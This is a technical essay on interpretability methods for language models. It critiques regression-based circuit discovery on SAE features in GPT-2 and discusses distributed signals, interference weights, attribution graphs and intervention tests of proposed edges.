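InterpBench tests whether a method finds the right connections between a handful of components and how often it reports false ones, but not how it handles a direction spread over thousands of units. An edge in these circuits joins two whole components, each with many dimensions, so the edge counts as correct whether the method has found the direction that carries the information or only a few of its coordinates. If CircuitLasso misses most of the edges in circuits this small, there is no reason to expect it to find hundreds of weaker ones.

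### Hunger and "himself"

Yin and colleagues also applied CircuitLasso to SAE features in GPT-2 small, with 32,768 features in each of the 12 layers. They used 8,551 sentences that linguists had labelled acceptable or unacceptable. They regressed each layer's features on those of the layer before, then trained a sparse classifier to predict the linguists' labels from the last layer's features. They then traced the strongest edges backwards from the features with the largest weights in the classifier.

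Some of the resulting paths are plausible. A feature for words ending in "-self" traces back through a similar feature in each earlier layer to layer 8, as one would expect if the residual stream simply carries the information forward. But the graph also has an edge from a feature for hunger and thirst in layer 11 to the "-self" feature in layer 12. Yin and colleagues call this edge spurious and suggest that the two concepts often occur in the same sentences.

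Averaging over tokens makes this kind of error likely. In one of the sentences, "He said that himself was hungry", the "-self" feature is active only on "himself", but averaging gives it a positive value for the whole sentence, and does the same for any feature that fires on "hungry". GPT-2 passes information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so nothing computed at "hungry" can have influenced "himself". A regression on separate tokens, restricted to connections that the model can use, would have avoided this error.

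The meanings of the features are a poor guide to which edges are causal. Yin and colleagues describe a path from an eating feature to a hunger feature as running the wrong way, because people get hungry before they eat. But a language model could use words about eating to detect that a text is about hunger. Only an intervention could show whether the edge is right.

They tested the features by removing them from GPT-2, and found that the features in the circuit accounted for the classifier's output about as well as those chosen by SHIFT, an intervention-based method. To test the edges, however, they set weights to zero in their own regression model and measured how its prediction changed. This shows which edges matter to the regression, but not whether GPT-2 uses them.

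The classifier also limits what the circuit can explain. It predicts the linguists' labels, which GPT-2 never has to produce, and it was right on 72.8% of test sentences. With a penalty strong enough to shrink its weights almost to zero, it was right on 69.1%, so the features added less than four percentage points.

Testing an edge in the model itself means removing the earlier feature and measuring the change in the later one. In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) correlated features in adjacent layers of GPT-2 small over 10 million tokens, then ran such tests. The correlation between two features was only weakly related to the causal effect of one on the other. They concluded that their graph often points to causal relations but is primarily correlational. Regression should do somewhat better than correlation because it removes indirect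 relations through other recorded features. However, nobody has run the same test on CircuitLasso's feature edges.

### A signal spread over a hundred neurons

Even an intervention can mislead if it changes one unit at a time. Return to the hundred neurons in which every pair correlates at 0.5, where the activation of each neuron is the shared signal plus independent noise, both with variance 1. Suppose that a later unit reads their average,

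$$y = \frac{x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_{100}}{100}.$$

The true circuit has a hundred edges, each with a weight of 0.01. A regression doesn't need all of them to predict $y$ well, because every neuron carries a copy of the same signal. From any $k$ of the neurons, it can explain a share of the variance equal to

$$\frac{1.01\,k}{k+1}.$$

That is 84% with five neurons and 92% with ten. A sparse regression may therefore select ten neurons and seem successful, although together they supply only a tenth of the later unit's input. With a new sample of tokens, the lasso might well select ten others.

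Because the regression leaves out ninety neurons, it gives each of the ten it keeps a weight of 0.092, about nine times the true value. Removing an edge from the regression therefore has a very different effect from removing the neuron from the network. The table compares the two effects on a token where the signal is much stronger than the noise.

| What the researcher removes | Drop in the regression's prediction | Drop in the actual reading |
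|---|---|---|
| One of the ten named neurons | 10% | 1% |
| All ten named neurons | 100% | 10% |
| Ten neurons the regression did not name | 0% | 10% |
| The direction shared by all hundred | 100% | 100% |

Removing a neuron here means replacing its activation with its average. Removing the direction means subtracting the mean of all hundred activations from each of them, which makes $y$ exactly zero.

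A researcher who tested the ten edges one by one in the network would find effects of 1% and might conclude that the graph was wrong or that the signal didn't matter. A method that tested all hundred and kept only effects above 5% would discard every edge, even if it measured each one perfectly. EAP and other methods that score edges individually have the same problem. Intervention deals with confounding but doesn't stop these methods from missing many small effects.

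A threshold makes single tests even less informative. If the later unit fires whenever the reading exceeds half its full value, it still fires after any 49 of the neurons are removed. Testing neurons one at a time or in pairs would therefore show no effect.

The regression may also select neurons that the later unit doesn't read. Suppose the unit reads the average of fifty of the neurons and ignores the other fifty, which carry the same signal. Ten of the neurons it reads explain 93% of the reading's variance, and ten that it ignores explain 89%, so with limited data and a penalty, a regression could easily select neurons from both groups. An intervention can tell the groups apart, because replacing ten of the neurons that the unit reads lowers the reading by 20%, while replacing ten of the others doesn't change it.

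The weights of the sparse regression give one possible direction to remove, but it involves only the ten named neurons, and removing it lowers the original reading by only 10%. The plain covariance of each neuron with the reading is a better choice. It is 1.01 for all hundred neurons, so the covariances recover the shared direction exactly. The gradient of the reading with respect to the neurons also recovers it, since it is 0.01 for each neuron, and it takes a single backward pass to compute. In a larger network the two methods can differ, because a neuron that carries the signal without affecting the reading can have a nonzero covariance but has a gradient of zero.

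### How many inputs a real neuron needs

Signals spread this evenly may be uncommon. In July 2026, Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, reported that MLP neurons depend mainly on a small fraction of the units before them. They studied four sizes of GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-0.5B. A neuron's input is a sum of contributions from earlier neurons, attention outputs and embeddings, and the model's weights determine how strongly each one contributes. Knittel and Pfister scored each earlier unit by the variance of its contribution,

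$$(\text{alignment with the neuron's input weights})^2 \times (\text{variance of the unit's activation}).$$

They then kept only the highest-scoring units for each neuron and replaced the rest with their averages. With 5% of the units kept, the altered inputs still distinguished active from inactive neurons with an AUROC above 0.9 in most layers. The AUROC is the probability that an active case has a higher value than an inactive one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

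They also applied the restriction to every neuron in the model at once. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, barely changed when each neuron kept most of its inputs, but rose as the restriction tightened. Choosing inputs separately for each neuron began to lose its advantage over keeping the same high-variance units for all neurons somewhere between 5% and 10% in the two smaller GPT-2 models, around 15% in the two larger ones, and between 15% and 25% in Qwen.

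These results count against treating the hundred-neuron example as typical, because real neurons evidently depend on some inputs much more than on others. In the example, keeping a random quarter of the inputs would preserve the reading almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.985 between the old and new values. When Knittel and Pfister kept a random quarter of the real inputs, the AUROC fell to between about 0.70 and 0.86.

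But a small fraction of a model's units can still be a large number. The last MLP layer of GPT-2 small comes after 33,792 neurons and 9,216 attention outputs, and 5% of these is about 2,150 units. Fewer matter on any one token, because most neurons are inactive most of the time. If 5% of the neurons are active, a tenth of the active ones is about 170 neurons. That is sparse relative to the whole model, but a graph that gives each neuron ten neighbours would leave out most of them.

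Their score also underrates shared directions, because it measures each unit separately. In the hundred-neuron example, each contribution has a variance of 0.0002, and together they add up to 0.02. The variance of the whole reading is 1.01, about fifty times as large, because the contributions rise and fall together. An unrelated neuron responsible for a thousandth of the variance would rank above every one of them. Knittel and Pfister point out that their selections are sufficient but may not be the smallest possible, and that they haven't shown that the selections are necessary. A shared direction could easily be necessary for a behaviour even if no unit that carries it ranks highly.

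### Groups found by plain co-activation

The best evidence for testing groups comes from the co-activation modules that Deng and colleagues found in Gemma 2 2B. They took the five most active SAE features at each token in each layer, and linked features in adjacent layers if their activations correlated above 0.9 over the tokens of a prompt. They then dropped features that fire on more than 1% of ordinary text, and treated each connected group of the remaining features as a module.

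The links are weak evidence because a prompt contains only a few dozen tokens, and two features that each fire on a single token correlate perfectly if it is the same token. The interventions provide stronger evidence. For instance, when Deng and colleagues asked about China's capital but set the China module to zero and amplified the Nigeria module, the model answered "Abuja". The table shows how often replacing a concept or relation in this way produced the correct answer for the new one.

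| Task | New concept | New relation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translating a word | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Transforming a verb | 48% | 23% | 19% |

The country results are strong, especially since the test questions were worded differently from the prompts used to find the modules. The verb results show that a group chosen by co-activation can fail badly. Deng and colleagues had to inspect the effects of removing modules to decide which ones represented a concept or relation, and they tuned the amplification strength. The success rates therefore apply to modules chosen with the help of interventions, not to modules taken straight from a graph.

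Deng and colleagues found that the modules captured concepts and relations more fully than individual features did, as one would expect if several features together represent each concept or relation. Plain co-activation has an advantage because it keeps redundant features together. A lasso might keep two or three of them and drop the rest, and removing only the ones it kept would leave much of the concept in place.

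### Interference between features

One could also build a graph from the model's weights instead of its activations. The direct effect of one feature on another is given by their *virtual weight*, which is the dot product of the direction the first feature writes to the residual stream and the direction the second reads from it. A virtual weight represents a real connection, so it avoids confounding, but superposition causes a different problem.

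In the example of the three features at 120 degrees to one another, if a later unit reads the direction of feature 2, feature 1 has a virtual weight of −½ to that unit only because their directions overlap. This weight exists even if features 1 and 2 never occur in the same text. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call such weights *interference weights* in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. In one of their small trained networks, interference weights and useful weights overlapped in size, so no size cut-off could separate them.

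*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) reports a clear case in a one-layer transformer. Of the direct connections from the token "IN" to possible next tokens, the one with the largest weight goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This connection can therefore only make the model's predictions worse, but it does little harm because other parts of the model usually outweigh it.

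*Attribution graphs* deal with this by describing one prompt at a time. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, first train a dictionary of features that predicts the outputs of the model's MLP layers from their inputs. For a given prompt, they hold the attention patterns and the normalisation fixed at the values the model actually used. The input to each feature is then a sum of contributions from earlier features, and the edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

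$$a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ on that prompt and $w_{s\to t}$ is the weight of all direct paths between the two. If $s$ is inactive, its edges are zero however large the weights are. Interference between features that never occur together therefore never appears. If both features are active, the interference stays in the graph, and it should, because it affects what the model computes on that prompt.

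A graph for all prompts needs some way of averaging. Ameisen and colleagues tried multiplying each virtual weight by a measure of how strongly the two features fire together,

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\,w_{s\to t}.$$

An edge then needs both a connection in the weights and co-activation in the data. Many more of the strongest connections made sense after this adjustment. But some connections with tiny weights now ranked highly because their features often fired together. The measure also handles inhibition badly, because if one feature reliably silences another, the two rarely fire together and their score is close to zero. A conditional-dependence graph could help here because it can give such a pair a strong negative edge, which the weights could then confirm or rule out.

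Removing interference doesn't necessarily leave a sparse graph. Turner, Wu and Batson's model has 2.9 million parameters but about 331 million virtual weights. Removing the 70% of virtual weights with the smallest effect on the model's output raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. The remaining 15% is still about 50 million weights for a single layer. Turner and colleagues suspect that a better choice of features would give a sparser graph. If it doesn't, a lasso graph with a few edges per feature would leave out most of the useful connections.

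Attribution graphs also need interventions to confirm them, because the feature dictionary only approximates the model. Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence of one feature on another in the graph with the effect of removing the first feature from the model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. They mostly test groups of similar features, called *supernodes*, which they assemble largely by hand because no automatic method worked well enough. When they suppressed the group of features for numbers ending in 6 while Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The features for the approximate size of the sum were mostly unaffected, which supports the graph's separate paths for the last digit and the size.

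### From a proposed edge to a test

In practice, a dependence graph helps researchers choose which groups of units to test. GPT-2 small's SAEs have about a billion possible edges between any two adjacent layers, far too many to test individually, but a few hundred groups are manageable. The graph should include only connections that the model can physically make, and it should treat tokens separately instead of averaging over sentences. These restrictions alone would remove the edge between "-self" and hunger in any sentence where "himself" comes first.

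The next step is to widen each proposed cause before testing it. If a lasso selects ten neurons, the researcher should add the units that correlate strongly with them and estimate a direction from the whole group, using covariances or gradients. Removing a direction is usually a cleaner test than replacing every unit. In the hundred-neuron example, replacing all the neurons with their averages removes a total variance of 200, including anything else they encode. Removing the shared direction removes only 101.

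The test should measure the proposed effect as well as the model's final output. For the hunger edge, this means removing the hunger direction in layer 11 and checking whether the "-self" feature changes in layer 12, using sentences where the hunger word comes first. Removing random groups of the same size, or random directions with about the same variance, shows how much change to expect from any such disturbance. Running the model on unrelated tasks shows whether the intervention has damaged it more generally.

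Varying the size of the group can reveal how widely the signal is spread. In the hundred-neuron example, removing any ten neurons lowers the reading by 10%, and removing any fifty lowers it by 50%. If only a few neurons carried the signal, the reading would hardly change until the group included them, and then it would fall sharply. When the later unit has a threshold, removing part of a redundant signal may have no visible effect, so it also helps to run the test in reverse, keeping the group active and replacing everything else with averages.

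Once a group has passed these tests, individual edges are worth examining to see how the computation is divided among its members. Starting with individual edges risks rejecting a real circuit because each of its parts has too little effect on its own.
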